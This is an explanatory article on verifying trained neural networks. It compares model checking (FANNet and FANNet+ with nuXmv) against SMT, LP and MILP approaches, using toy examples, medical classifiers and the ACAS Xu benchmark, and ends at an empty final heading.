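# Model checking for verifying trained neural networks, compared with SAT, SMT and linear programming

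## What does it mean to verify a trained network, and what does a model checker do?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about how a trained network behaves on every input in some set. Testing cannot do this, because it checks only the inputs tried, and a network with real-valued inputs has infinitely many. Most verification tools translate the statement into one large problem for a constraint solver or an optimiser. Model checking comes from a different tradition. Computer scientists have developed it for hardware and software since the early 1980s. A model checker works on a description of a system as states and the steps between them.

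### The network and the property

Once training has ended, a network is a fixed function: numbers go in, pass through layers of arithmetic, and come out as other numbers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the layer with index i as

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where zᵢ₋₁ holds the values from the layer before, training has set the weights Wᵢ and the biases bᵢ, and σ is a simple non-linear "activation function". In a feed-forward network values move only from one layer to the next, never back. The activation function that verification research has studied most is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A feed-forward network with this activation in its hidden layers is a ReLU network.

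A very small one will do for most of what follows. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(2x), f(x) = h₁ − h₂

For positive x the output is x − 2x = −x, and for all other x it is 0.

An input–output property has the form "if x is in D_in, then f(x) is in D_out", where the user chooses both sets. If D_in is the interval from −2 to 3 and D_out is all numbers up to 1, the property holds, because f never rises above 0. If the user instead requires outputs of at least −2, the property fails, and x = 3 is a counterexample, because f(3) = −3.

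Robustness is the standard case. A classifier computes one score per label and assigns the label with the highest score. Suppose it gives an input x₀ the label c. Then D_in contains every input within ε of x₀, and D_out contains every list of scores in which c scores higher than every other label. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a cat photograph in which the brightness of each pixel may shift by up to 0.1. The network is robust around that photograph if it labels every such variant "cat". *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) shows a network failing such a requirement by labelling a picture of a green traffic light as red after a change to a single pixel.

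Robustness requires a single label to have the top score for every input in the region. The formula that Huang and colleagues print requires only that each input have some label with the top score, which is trivially true of every classifier. Their explanation below the formula gives the first condition, which is evidently what they meant. A proof of robustness for one photograph covers only the neighbourhood of that photograph, and it does not show that the label is correct.

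### From a ReLU to a solver query

Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, which is an x that satisfies both "x is in D_in" and "f(x) is not in D_out". If no such x exists, the property holds. The field's annual competition also uses this convention, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each specification file describes a violation, and a tool proves the property by showing that the description has no solution.

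A SAT solver does this kind of search over variables that are true or false. It picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, and if it reaches a contradiction, records the reason and backtracks. An SMT solver extends the search to numbers and other kinds of data. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the method with the formula (x ≥ y) and (y > 0 or x > 0) and (y ≤ 0). The solver first replaces each inequality with a true/false variable. Its SAT engine then proposes an assignment, such as "x ≥ y true, y > 0 false, x > 0 true". Another component, the theory solver, checks whether any numbers satisfy those inequalities together. In this case, x = 1 and y = 0 do. If no numbers did, the theory solver would return an explanation of the conflict, and the SAT engine would try another assignment.

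A ReLU y = max(0, x) fits this scheme because it consists of two straight pieces. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* encodes it as two implications:

(x > 0 ⇒ y = x) and (x ≤ 0 ⇒ y = 0)

Each ReLU is therefore a choice between an active case and an inactive case, and once a solver has fixed every choice, only linear constraints remain. The toy network has two ReLUs, so there are four combinations. If both are active, then x > 0 and f(x) = −x, which cannot exceed 1. If both are inactive, f(x) = 0. The two mixed combinations are impossible because x and 2x never have different signs. No combination gives an output above 1, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the property holds.

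Four cases are easy to check, but the number of cases doubles with every ReLU. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that a naive encoding of n ReLUs can split the problem into 2ⁿ linear subproblems, and that solvers run into this growth in practice. It also proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The paper's solver handles each ReLU directly as a constraint, lets the search violate it temporarily, and splits it into cases only when repairs fail.

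### The same ReLU as an optimisation problem

Linear programming (LP) maximises or minimises a linear expression of real variables under linear constraints. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) also allows variables that must take whole values, and one variable with the values 0 and 1 is enough to express a ReLU. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, assume a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the ReLU's input x, with l below 0 and u above it, and write

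y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

For the first hidden unit of the toy network, l = −2 and u = 3, so the two constraints that contain a become y ≤ 3a and y ≤ x + 2(1 − a). If a = 1, then y ≤ x, and since y ≥ x, y = x. If a = 0, then y ≤ 0, and since y ≥ 0, y = 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. People call this a "big-M" encoding, after versions that replace both bounds with a single large constant M. If the bounds show that x can never be negative, or never positive, the ReLU has only one possible case and needs no 0/1 variable. This is why Tjeng and colleagues put considerable effort into computing tight bounds before the main search begins.

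MILP solvers get their speed from the LP relaxation, which lets a take any value between 0 and 1. The problem becomes an ordinary LP, which is far easier to solve, but the constraints now admit values that no ReLU produces. At x = 0 the true output is 0, while the relaxed constraints allow outputs up to 1.2 (at a = 0.4), which is also the maximum of f over the whole relaxed toy network. The true maximum is 0, and interval arithmetic, which adds up the possible range of each unit, gives a much looser bound of 3. A bound of 1.2 does not prove that f stays at or below 1, so the solver splits the problem into two branches, fixing a for the first unit at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. With a = 0, h₁ = 0 and f cannot exceed 0. With a = 1, h₁ = x, and since h₂ is at least 2x, f is again at most 0. Both branches are below 1, so the proof is complete without a split on the second ReLU. This method,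 called branch and bound, computes a bound from the relaxation, discards the branch if the bound proves the property there, and splits again if not.

Current tools largely refine this loop. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines branch and bound with a fast way of passing linear bounds through the layers on a graphics processor, and it also uses a MILP formulation for smaller networks. A tool can fit more than one of the labels "SMT", "LP" and "MILP". Ladner and colleagues report that NeuralSAT, which came fourth, follows the architecture of an SMT solver and calls an LP solver inside it.

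### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if its "property holds" verdicts are always right. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict and never reports a false violation. The LP relaxation on its own is sound because its constraints allow everything the real network can do, so a proof about the larger set also covers the network. It is not complete, because on the toy network it stops at 1.2 and can neither prove the property nor produce a genuine counterexample. Adding branch and bound makes it complete. With a time limit, as Tjeng and colleagues note, a complete verifier also leaves some questions open, and its advantage is that a longer limit lets it answer more of them.

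*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* also applies the words "sound" and "complete" to encodings. There, a formula is sound if it captures every behaviour of the network and complete if it adds no others. The two usages are compatible because a sound formula can support a proof, and any counterexample found with a complete formula is real.

A soundness guarantee also applies only to the network as the encoding describes it. Most encodings use exact real numbers, while networks run in rounded computer arithmetic, and SMT encodings that follow every bit are usually harder to solve. This difference is large enough to affect the competition's scoring. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance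 on the input. A counterexample whose output meets the violation condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that has proved the property.

### States, steps and temporal logic

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, founded model checking. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for it. Model checking begins with a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of starting states, and a relation that lists the allowed steps from one state to another. To state properties, one must also label each state with the basic facts that are true in it. A transition system with these labels is called a Kripke structure. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) writes it as M = (S,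 I, δ, L), where S is the set of states, I the set of initial states, δ the transition relation, and L the labelling. The paper argues that researchers have largely neglected formal methods beyond SAT and LP for networks.

A pedestrian crossing makes a simple example. Its controller has three states:

- **idle**, with the label {cars}: cars have a green light and nobody has pressed the button
- **waiting**, with the labels {cars, request}: somebody has pressed it and cars still have green
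- **walking**, with the label {walk}: pedestrians have green

The controller starts in idle, where it can stay or go to waiting. From waiting it can stay or go to walking, and from walking it returns to idle. A run is any endless sequence of states that follows these steps.

Temporal logic is a language for statements about runs. Its main operators are X ("in the next state"), G ("in every state from now on"), F ("now or in some later state") and U ("until"). The formula p U q requires q to hold at some point and p to hold at every step before then. Linear temporal logic (LTL) applies these operators to single runs, and a system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. A model checker would return the following for the crossing.

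| Formula | Meaning | Verdict | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬(cars ∧ walk) | cars and pedestrians never have green together | holds | none |
| G (request → X walk) | pedestrians get green one step after any request | fails | idle, waiting, waiting |
| G (request → F walk) | every request eventually leads to green | fails | idle, then waiting for ever |

Both formulas fail because the controller can stay in the waiting state, but their counterexamples differ. The formula with X is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Three states are enough to refute it, whatever happens afterwards. The formula with F is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of waiting refutes it, because the light might still change at the next step, so a model checker returns a path into a loop that the system can repeat forever.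 The engineer has to judge whether the loop is a fault in the crossing or only in the model. If the real controller has a timer that forces the change, the model is incomplete.

Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the branching of possible futures instead of one run at a time. It puts a path quantifier before each temporal operator, either A for "on all paths from here" or E for "on at least one path from here". For the crossing, AG (request → AF walk) fails for the reason already given, but AG (request → EF walk) holds, because the crossing can always get from waiting to walking. LTL cannot express the second formula, because deleting the step from waiting to walking would make that formula false, whereas an LTL formula that is true of every run stays true when some runs are removed.

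### Three ways to search, and why the search gets hard

An explicit-state model checker visits the states one by one, stores each in memory, and follows every allowed step until it finds no new states. For simple safety properties, this is an ordinary graph search, and the path to the first state that violates the property is the counterexample.

Symbolic model checking handles whole sets of states at once, using formulas to represent them. A short formula such as "x ≤ 127" can stand for a huge number of states. The method begins with a formula for the starting states, computes a formula for everything reachable in one more step, and repeats this until the set stops growing. In the crossing example, the set grows from {idle} to {idle, waiting} to all three states, and then stops changing. The classic data structure for such sets is the binary decision diagram, a graph in which each decision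 node tests one true/false variable and has one outgoing edge for each answer. Each path ends in "true" or "false". If every path tests the variables in the same order and the graph merges duplicate parts and drops redundant tests, each set has exactly one diagram, so a program can compare two sets quickly.

Bounded model checking hands the work to a SAT or SMT solver. For a chosen number of steps k, it makes a separate copy of the state variables for each moment and writes one formula:

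I(s₀) ∧ δ(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ δ(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ "these states violate the property"

A solution is a counterexample path of k steps. For the crossing and the formula with X, k = 1 gives no solution because the run has only just reached waiting, and k = 2 gives the path idle, waiting, waiting. If the solver finds no solution, the property holds for k steps, but a longer path could still violate it unless a separate argument shows that k steps are enough. Model checking done this way differs little from the solver-based methods, since the unrolled formula is itself a satisfiability problem of the same general kind that an SMT-based network verifier solves.

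The main obstacle for model checking is state explosion. A system with n variables of b bits each has up to 2ⁿᵇ states, so ten 8-bit variables can give 2⁸⁰, about 10²⁴. The state counts of independent components also multiply, so twenty independent crossings with 3 states each have 3²⁰ states together, about 3.5 billion. Loops by themselves add no states; the crossing has only three even though it can run forever. Naseer and colleagues, however, attribute part of the problem to loops because they create infinitely long paths.

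Neural networks are a hard case because they hold many numbers and each number needs many bits. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel can take 2⁶²⁷² different values, even without counting the network's hidden units. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which is small by current standards. Storing those 300 values at 32 bits each takes 9,600 bits, so a model that treated each value as a free state variable would have 2⁹⁶⁰⁰ possible states.

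## How has a model checker been applied directly to a trained classifier, and what did it find?

The most direct way to use a model checker on a classifier is to write the trained network in the checker's input language and check whether the network's classification can change. Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) did this in *FANNet* with a small network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia. In 2023, Naseer and colleagues presented FANNet+, a faster version, and also tested it on a heart-disease network and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Both frameworks translate the network for nuXmv, a symbolic model checker that can handle integers and real numbers and uses an SMT solver.

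The 2023 paper presents FANNet as the first attempt to analyse a neural network by model checking. Naseer's doctoral thesis, *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks* (2024), which collects this line of work, makes a narrower claim. Its timeline places two other model-checking efforts, both from 2019, before FANNet and describes FANNet as the first complete bounded model checking of a network through an SMT solver.

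### The noise around one patient

FANNet starts from a seed, which is an input from the test set that the network classifies correctly, and asks whether noise within some bound can change the class. With a bound of 11%, each input value x becomes

x + x · k/100

where k is a whole number from −11 to 11 that the model checker may choose separately for each input. The list of chosen values is the noise vector. Only after adding the noise does the model normalise the inputs (it subtracts the mean of the training data and divides by the standard deviation) and pass them to the first layer.

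Most robustness research instead adds noise of the same absolute size to every normalised input. Naseer prefers noise proportional to the raw reading because real disturbances act on that reading. The leukaemia network withstands 11% proportional noise, but its tolerance for absolute noise fell below 0.01, the smallest step in that analysis. A shift of 0.01 on a normalised scale is a fixed fraction of a gene's whole range, so it can be a large part of a low reading. Proportional noise also has a limitation, because it leaves a reading of zero unchanged whatever the bound.

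Because k is a whole number, the model has finitely many noise vectors, and a verdict covers only those. Naseer and colleagues report a tolerance of 11% "assuming input noise to be the integer percentage values". A network whose decision flipped at 10.5% noise on one gene and flipped back by 11% would still pass. Most verifiers prove a stronger form of robustness that covers every real number within the bound.

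### From a network to nine states

A network with two inputs is enough to show the construction. Let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − 1)

and let the class be A if h₁ exceeds h₂, and B otherwise. The seed is (3, 1), and the noise adds either 0 or 1 to each input.

| Noise on x₁ and x₂ | Noisy input | h₁ | h₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | A |
| 1, 0 | (4, 1) | 3 | 1 | A |
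| 0, 1 | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1, 1 | (4, 2) | 2 | 3 | B |

Two of the four noise vectors flip the class, and both put noise on x₂.

A literal transition system for this network would have one state for the input, one for the hidden layer's values, and one for the class. The property mentions only the class, which is not yet determined while the hidden layer is computing, so the state labels do not change during that part of the run. FANNet therefore replaces that part with a single step, called a jump transition. This removes the hidden layers from the state graph and moves their arithmetic into the formula that defines the step.

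The remaining states are a starting state and one state for every pairing of a noise vector with a class. With n noise vectors and C classes, there are 1 + nC states. The starting state has a transition to each of the nC others, and each of those has a transition to all nC of them, including itself, so there are nC + (nC)² = nC(nC + 1) transitions. In the example, n = 4 and C = 2, which gives 9 states and 72 transitions.

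These counts are generous. A network is a function, so each noise vector leads to exactly one class, and four of the eight pairings (such as "no noise, class B") never occur. Only 5 states and 20 transitions are reachable. In nuXmv's language the example can look like this:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  n1  : 0..1;                        -- noise on x1
  n2  : 0..1;                        -- noise on x2
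  out : {start, classA, classB};
DEFINE
  x1 := 3 + n1;
  x2 := 1 + n2;
  h1 := case x1 > x2  : x1 - x2;   TRUE : 0; esac;
  h2 := case 2*x2 > 1 : 2*x2 - 1;  TRUE : 0; esac;
INIT
  out = start & n1 = 0 & n2 = 0
TRANS
  next(out) = case next(h1) > next(h2) : classA;
                   TRUE : classB; esac
LTLSPEC X G (out = classA)
```

The lines under VAR declare the variables that make up a state. The lines under DEFINE, which include the hidden units, are abbreviations and add no states. TRANS describes the allowed steps. The next state may have any noise, and its class must be the one the network computes for that noise. The last line requires class A in every state after the start. This requirement fails, and a counterexample is the step from the start to the state with n1 = 0, n2 = 1 and class B.

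One step is always enough to find such a violation, because every possible output state of a feed-forward network is one step from the start. Naseer therefore sets the completeness threshold at paths of two states, so if no path of that length violates the property, longer paths don't either. Bounded model checking normally can't rule out violations on paths longer than its bound, but here it gives a full answer from a formula that encodes a single step.

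### How large n becomes, and what symbolic noise changes

In practice, n is far larger than 4. The heart-disease network has 13 inputs, and Naseer and colleagues add noise only to the four continuous ones. A noise bound of 1% allows three values for each of them (−1, 0 and 1), so n = 3⁴ = 81 and the model has 163 states. At 2%, n = 5⁴ = 625, with 1,251 states. At 10%, n = 21⁴ = 194,481, with 388,963 states and about 151 billion transitions. FANNet's average time per check rose from about 430 seconds to 13,770 and then to 87,800, more than a day.

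FANNet+ takes the noise out of the states. It declares the noise as a symbol without limits and writes the limits into the property. In the listing above, two things would change:

```
VAR
  n1 : integer;
  n2 : integer;
LTLSPEC (G (out != classB)) |
        (F !(0 <= n1 & n1 <= 1 & 0 <= n2 & n2 <= 1))
```

The property now requires that, in every run, either the class is never B or the noise leaves its bounds at some point. States that differ only in their noise now have the same labels, and FANNet+ merges them. This leaves one starting state and one state for each of the C classes, with C(C + 1) transitions between them. The example therefore has 3 states and 6 transitions. A further step replaces the classes with "correct" and "misclassified", which leaves three states for any number of classes.

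Naseer and colleagues state the merging rule as a conjecture that two states can merge exactly when their labels agree. This is true for the states the conjecture covers, because each state's only step leads back to itself. In general, equal labels are not enough, because the states might lead to different futures.

Although the graph is small, the solver must still determine whether the state "misclassified" is reachable, which depends on whether any noise within the bounds drives the arithmetic to the wrong class. According to the paper, the property becomes harder to check, but the smaller model more than makes up for it. The time fell from over 24 hours to about 15 seconds on the heart-disease network at 10% noise, and from about 2.4 hours to under a second on the leukaemia network, which is roughly where the headline figure of "up to 8,000 times" comes from.

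The number of states also predicts running time poorly. At 11% noise on five inputs, the leukaemia model has n = 23⁵ = 6,436,343 noise vectors and nearly 13 million states, 33 times as many as the heart-disease model at 10%. Yet FANNet took at most a few hours on the leukaemia model, compared with a day on the heart-disease model. The heart-disease network has three hidden layers and the leukaemia network has one, so the depth of the arithmetic probably matters more than the size of the graph. This is consistent with nuXmv being a symbolic tool. The 2023 paper describes FANNet as explicit-state model checking, but FANNet also ran on nuXmv, and "explicit" seems to refer to how the model lists the noise.

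### Noise tolerance, and a collection of counterexamples

For each seed, FANNet starts with a wide noise bound and narrows it each time the model checker returns a counterexample. The first bound at which the property holds is the noise tolerance for that seed. The procedure is valid because narrowing the bound only removes noise vectors, so a property that holds at 11% also holds at 5%. The network's tolerance is the lowest value over all the seeds, so a single patient whose classification changes under little noise can determine it.

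In the two-input example, a bound of 1 fails and a bound of 0 holds, so the tolerance is 0. With real-valued noise a and b on the two inputs, the classifier still outputs class A as long as 3b < 1 + a. Any noise from 0 up to just below 1/3 therefore does not change the class, and the tolerance is 0 only because the steps are coarse.

FANNet can also use the model checker to collect all the counterexamples. After the model checker returns the noise vector (0, 1), for example, FANNet weakens the property to "the class is A, or the noise is (0, 1)" and runs the check again. This time the model checker returns (1, 1). When that vector is excluded too, the property holds, so these are the only two counterexamples. Both include noise on x₂, but only the second includes noise on x₁. For this small example, this proves that noise on x₁ alone cannot flip the class.

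From such collections, the authors estimate two further properties:

- **Robustness bias** (the earlier papers call it training bias) means that noise of a given size flips inputs of one class more readily than inputs of another.
- **Input-node sensitivity** concerns a single input: an input is insensitive if noise on it does not change the class. It can also be insensitive to noise in one direction only.

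For real networks the collection of noise vectors is rarely complete, because FANNet+ stops after five minutes per input. Each vector in it is a proven fact about the network, but tallies of the vectors are not proofs. The tallies can't be treated as ordinary statistics either, because the solver returns whichever vectors its search reaches first and may produce hundreds of near-identical ones from one corner of the noise range. The definition of bias requires "a significantly large number of noise patterns" but sets no threshold. Proving a claim about a single input node would require a query that adds noise only to that node.

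### What the two medical networks showed

The leukaemia data describe 72 patients by 7,129 genetic attributes each. The network has one hidden layer of 20 units and was trained on 38 patients, using only the five most informative attributes. It classified 32 of the other 34 patients correctly, and those 32 are the seeds. The network's size is slightly uncertain. The 2023 paper gives 141 parameters, while the code repository, *Optimized SMT-based model checking for trained DNN analysis*, lists a 5–20–2 network with 160. Counting every weight and bias gives 162, and 141 would fit a network with a single output. The paper's statement that FANNet+ handles networks about 80 times larger agrees with the repository's figure.

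All 32 seed inputs, one per patient, kept their class at 11% noise, the network's official tolerance. The model checker found counterexamples for 3 of them at 20% noise, for 5 at 30% and for 8 at 40%. The other 24 therefore kept their class at nearly four times the official tolerance.

The heart-disease network, with 622 parameters, was much more fragile. Of its 36 seeds, 5 failed at 2% noise, 8 at 5% and 13 at 10%. The other 23 withstood 10%. The network's tolerance is below 1%, so for at least one patient a 1% change in the readings can reverse the prediction. A doctor would probably learn more from the results for each seed than from the network's single tolerance figure.

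Naseer and colleagues also compared FANNet with plain testing, in which a MATLAB program ran the leukaemia network on every noise vector. Because the noise takes only whole percentages, this test is exhaustive and establishes the same fact as the model checker. Testing was considerably faster over the range they tried, which went up to 7%. They stress that its running time, and especially its memory use, grew more steeply, and they expect model checking to do better on larger problems. That is plausible for wide bounds and many inputs, but it makes little difference to the main result. Testing 6.4 million noise vectors for each of 32 patients takes about 206 million runs of a network with some 140 weights, which an efficient program on an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The MATLAB program used so much memory because it stored all the noise combinations in advance, which a test does not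 need to do.

The leukaemia network was strongly biased towards acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL), which makes up about 70% of its training data. The rest is acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). Every misclassification FANNet collected labelled an AML patient as ALL, and FANNet+ found very few in the opposite direction. The test set contains 20 ALL patients and 14 AML patients, so the imbalance doesn't come from having more AML patients to misclassify. The heart-disease network, trained on classes in a ratio of 55 to 45, erred in both directions and showed only a moderate bias.

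Naseer and colleagues attributed the leukaemia result to the unbalanced training data. Naseer tested this explanation in the thesis by training ten networks on the full data and ten on data from which random ALL patients had been removed until the classes were equal. With balanced data, the bias disappeared at low noise but reversed at higher noise, making ALL patients the more vulnerable group. Unequal class sizes are therefore only part of the cause.

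The finding about the fifth gene shows that an incomplete set of counterexamples can mislead. FANNet found none with positive noise on this input, which suggested that the network was immune to upward errors there. But FANNet had run out of time before reaching them, and FANNet+ did find some. On the heart-disease network, FANNet+ collected up to 2,181 counterexamples in the time FANNet took to collect at most 117. The later paper therefore calls the fifth gene "relatively insensitive" to positive noise.

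Naseer later used the collections to repair training data with a program called UnbiasedNets. It uses misclassification rates to decide how many artificial patients each class needs, uses the measured noise tolerance to place them, and removes near-duplicates. Over ten rounds of training on the leukaemia data, the average bias score fell from 0.223 to 0.124. SMOTE, an established method that creates artificial samples between existing ones, reached 0.145, but with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.08 the two results are hard to tell apart. On a data set of iris flowers, whose classes were equal in size from the start, the score rose slightly with UnbiasedNets, from 0.473 to 0.491.

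### The aircraft-avoidance benchmark

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its 45 prototype networks have become a standard benchmark for verification. Each network has five inputs, which are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the unmanned aircraft's, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and a total of 13,305 parameters. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system follows the advice with the lowest score. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians.

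| Property | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder at least 55,947.691 away, own speed at least 1,145, intruder's at most 60 | the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1,500 |
| 2 | same as property 1 | "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score |
| 3 | intruder 1,500 to 1,800 away, within 0.06 of straight ahead, heading at least 3.10 (towards own aircraft), own speed at least 980, intruder's at least 960 | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |
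| 4 | same distance and direction as property 3, heading 0 (the same as one's own), own speed at least 1,000, intruder's 700 to 800 | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |

These four are safety properties in the aviation sense, and all have the input–output form. Under properties 3 and 4, the network must not report that all is well when another aircraft is close ahead. None of the four has a seed, so the model checker must check a whole region of inputs, which FANNet could not do within 24 hours. Symbolic noise does not help much either, because the limits of a large region can make the property too big to check, as Naseer and colleagues explain.

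The first attempt used a regular grid of sample points, which took a few seconds per network and found no violations. The grid was very coarse. For property 2, it sampled the intruder's speed in steps of 500, although the property only covers speeds up to 60. The SMT tools showed that violations of property 2 are in fact common.

Their main method, random input segmentation, divides the range of each input into a few segments. It varies one input over its full range while fixing the others, and repeats this for each input. To fix the others, it goes through every combination of their segments and picks a random value from each segment. For property 2, the numbers of segments are 3, 4, 4, 2 and 2. If one input varies at a time, as in the published algorithm, this gives 64 + 48 + 48 + 96 + 96 = 352 cases, each a straight line through a five-dimensional region. The model checker examines each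 case independently, so many processors can share the work.

A violation on one of these lines is a violation of the original property, because every line lies inside the region. If none of the lines contains a violation, there could still be one in the space between them. The method can therefore refute a property but never prove it, so FANNet+ reports "no counterexample found" instead of "holds".

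The paper nevertheless calls the method sound because the method examines a subset of the valid inputs. In the usual sense, it is sound only because it never returns the verdict "property holds", and treating "no counterexample found" as "holds" would make it unsound. The subset argument does establish that the method reports no false violations, which is one half of completeness. An LP relaxation, by contrast, can prove a property but cannot reliably refute one.

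### Compared with Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex and its successor Marabou, both SMT-based tools, ran the same 180 checks (four properties on 45 networks), with a limit of two hours per check. The totals below are counted from the verdicts in the paper's appendix.

| Property | Reluplex | Marabou | FANNet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 proved, 24 timed out | 28 proved, 17 timed out | 45 timed out |
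| 2 | 40 refuted, 2 proved, 3 timed out | 34 refuted, 1 proved, 10 timed out | 34 refuted, 11 timed out |
| 3 | 3 refuted, 42 proved | 3 refuted, 42 proved | 3 refuted, 40 timed out, 2 without a counterexample |
| 4 | 3 refuted, 42 proved | 3 refuted, 42 proved | 4 refuted, 10 timed out, 31 without a counterexample |

FANNet+ did reasonably well at finding violations. It refuted property 2 for 34 networks, all of which Reluplex also refuted. FANNet+ and Marabou each found three violations that the other missed within the time limit. FANNet+ timed out on six networks for which Reluplex found a counterexample, so the appendix's claim that FANNet+ found one whenever either of the other tools did is too strong. The main text correctly makes an exception for timeouts.

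Reluplex proved 107 of the 180 statements and Marabou proved 113, while FANNet+ by design proved none. FANNet+ also rarely reached "no counterexample found", except on property 4. A single unfinished case counts as a timeout for the whole property, so on property 1 every network had at least one case that FANNet+ could not finish in time, even though each case is much smaller than the full question that Marabou settled 28 times. According to the paper, the comparison was meant to check whether the tools agree, not which is faster. The conditions were unequal because Reluplex and Marabou ran inside a virtual machine, which would tend to slow them down.

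The tools disagreed on one of the 180 checks. For the network labelled 2_2, FANNet+ refuted property 4, and both SMT tools proved it. Naseer and colleagues report that they confirmed their counterexample with Marabou's Python interface, and they conclude that FANNet+ was right and the other two wrong. The counterexample they print is

[1600, 3, 0, 1100, 720]

Four of these values satisfy the conditions of property 4, but the second, the direction of the intruder, does not. The property limits it to between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, and a value of 3 radians, about 172 degrees, places the intruder almost directly behind. The property does not apply there, so running the network on this point cannot show a violation. The printed angle may be a mistake. No violation is known, however, and the two proofs stand unless someone produces a counterexample inside the region.

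### From model checking to sampling

Naseer acknowledges in the thesis that model checking "for practically-sized networks remains an open challenge", and the work on the ACAS Xu networks uses QuanDA instead of model checking. QuanDA is a program that runs largely on a graphics processor and estimates the probability that a property holds for a randomly chosen input. It divides the range of every unit into five segments, samples combinations of them, and passes the estimated probabilities from layer to layer. One round takes about four and a half minutes.

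The estimates do not agree with the earlier proofs. Reluplex, Marabou or both proved property 1 for 29 of the networks, so the probability for those networks must be exactly 1. QuanDA's estimates for them lie between 0 and 0.76, and most are 0.01 or less. The estimates would still conflict with the proofs if they were read as probabilities of a violation, because those for property 4 would then be far too high. For network 1_1, for example, the estimate is 0.6, although both SMT tools proved that no violation exists. A likely reason is that QuanDA keeps a separate distribution for each unit and so does not record which values occur together. The thesis gives a deviation of at most 0.05 with 87% confidence, but that guarantee applies to the averaging within a single layer, and Naseer notes that no such bound is available for the final output.

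## Which properties need model checking, and which reduce to a single solver query?

An SMT solver could have proved everything that FANNet and FANNet+ proved about the two medical networks, without a model checker. A feed-forward network has no loop, so a long run of the model adds nothing to a single pass through the network.

In the two-input example, the property was X G (out = classA), or "class A in every state after the start". Because one step is enough to expose any violation, the property fails exactly when these constraints have a common solution:

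```
n1 ∈ {0, 1},  n2 ∈ {0, 1}
x1 = 3 + n1,  x2 = 1 + n2
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2),  h2 = max(0, 2·x2 − 1)
h1 ≤ h2
```

One solution is n1 = 0, n2 = 1, the same counterexample as before. Bounded model checking produces the same constraints. For k = 1, its formula is I(s₀) ∧ δ(s₀, s₁) ∧ "s₁ has class B". In this model, the step relation δ relates the next class to the next noise vector and ignores s₀, so the constraint I(s₀) on the starting state has no effect.

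FANNet+ uses a longer formula, which requires that either the class is never B or the noise leaves its bounds at some point. The second condition looks like a liveness property. To violate the formula, a run must reach class B and keep the noise within its bounds forever. Repeating any noise vector that satisfies the constraints above at every step produces such a run, so the solver query is again the same.

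### Tolerance, bias and sensitivity as repeated queries

Noise tolerance can be found through a search over robustness queries, although Naseer and colleagues call it a stronger property than robustness. Their two definitions contain the same formula and differ only in the noise bound, which the user supplies for robustness and searches for the largest working value of for tolerance. Lowering the bound from 50% to 11% one percentage point at a time takes 40 queries, while binary search needs at most six. A MILP solver can treat the whole search as one problem by minimising the noise bound under the constraint that the class changes.

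A solver is also enough to collect counterexamples, since adding one constraint for each noise vector already found stops the solver from returning it again. Solver developers call this task AllSAT or AllSMT. *The nuXmv Symbolic Model Checker* (Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, 2014) lists AllSMT queries among the services that nuXmv gets from its SMT solver.

Robustness bias, taken literally, is harder to check. Its definition requires a large number of noise vectors that each leave a patient of one class correctly classified but cause a patient of the other class to be misclassified. Checking one vector requires two copies of the network with the same noise, and establishing "a large number" requires counting. FANNet's tallies do not compare patients in this way.

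The definition of input-node sensitivity can be read in two ways. In the 2019 paper, Naseer and colleagues add noise to one input and leave the others unchanged, so the check is a single query. The 2023 paper adds that the verdict should not depend on the noise on the other inputs. A strict reading of this requires comparing two noisy input vectors that differ only at the node under study. In the example, x₁ is insensitive on both readings, because the class is A without noise on x₂ and B with it, whatever the noise on x₁.

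### Is this "beyond SAT and LP"?

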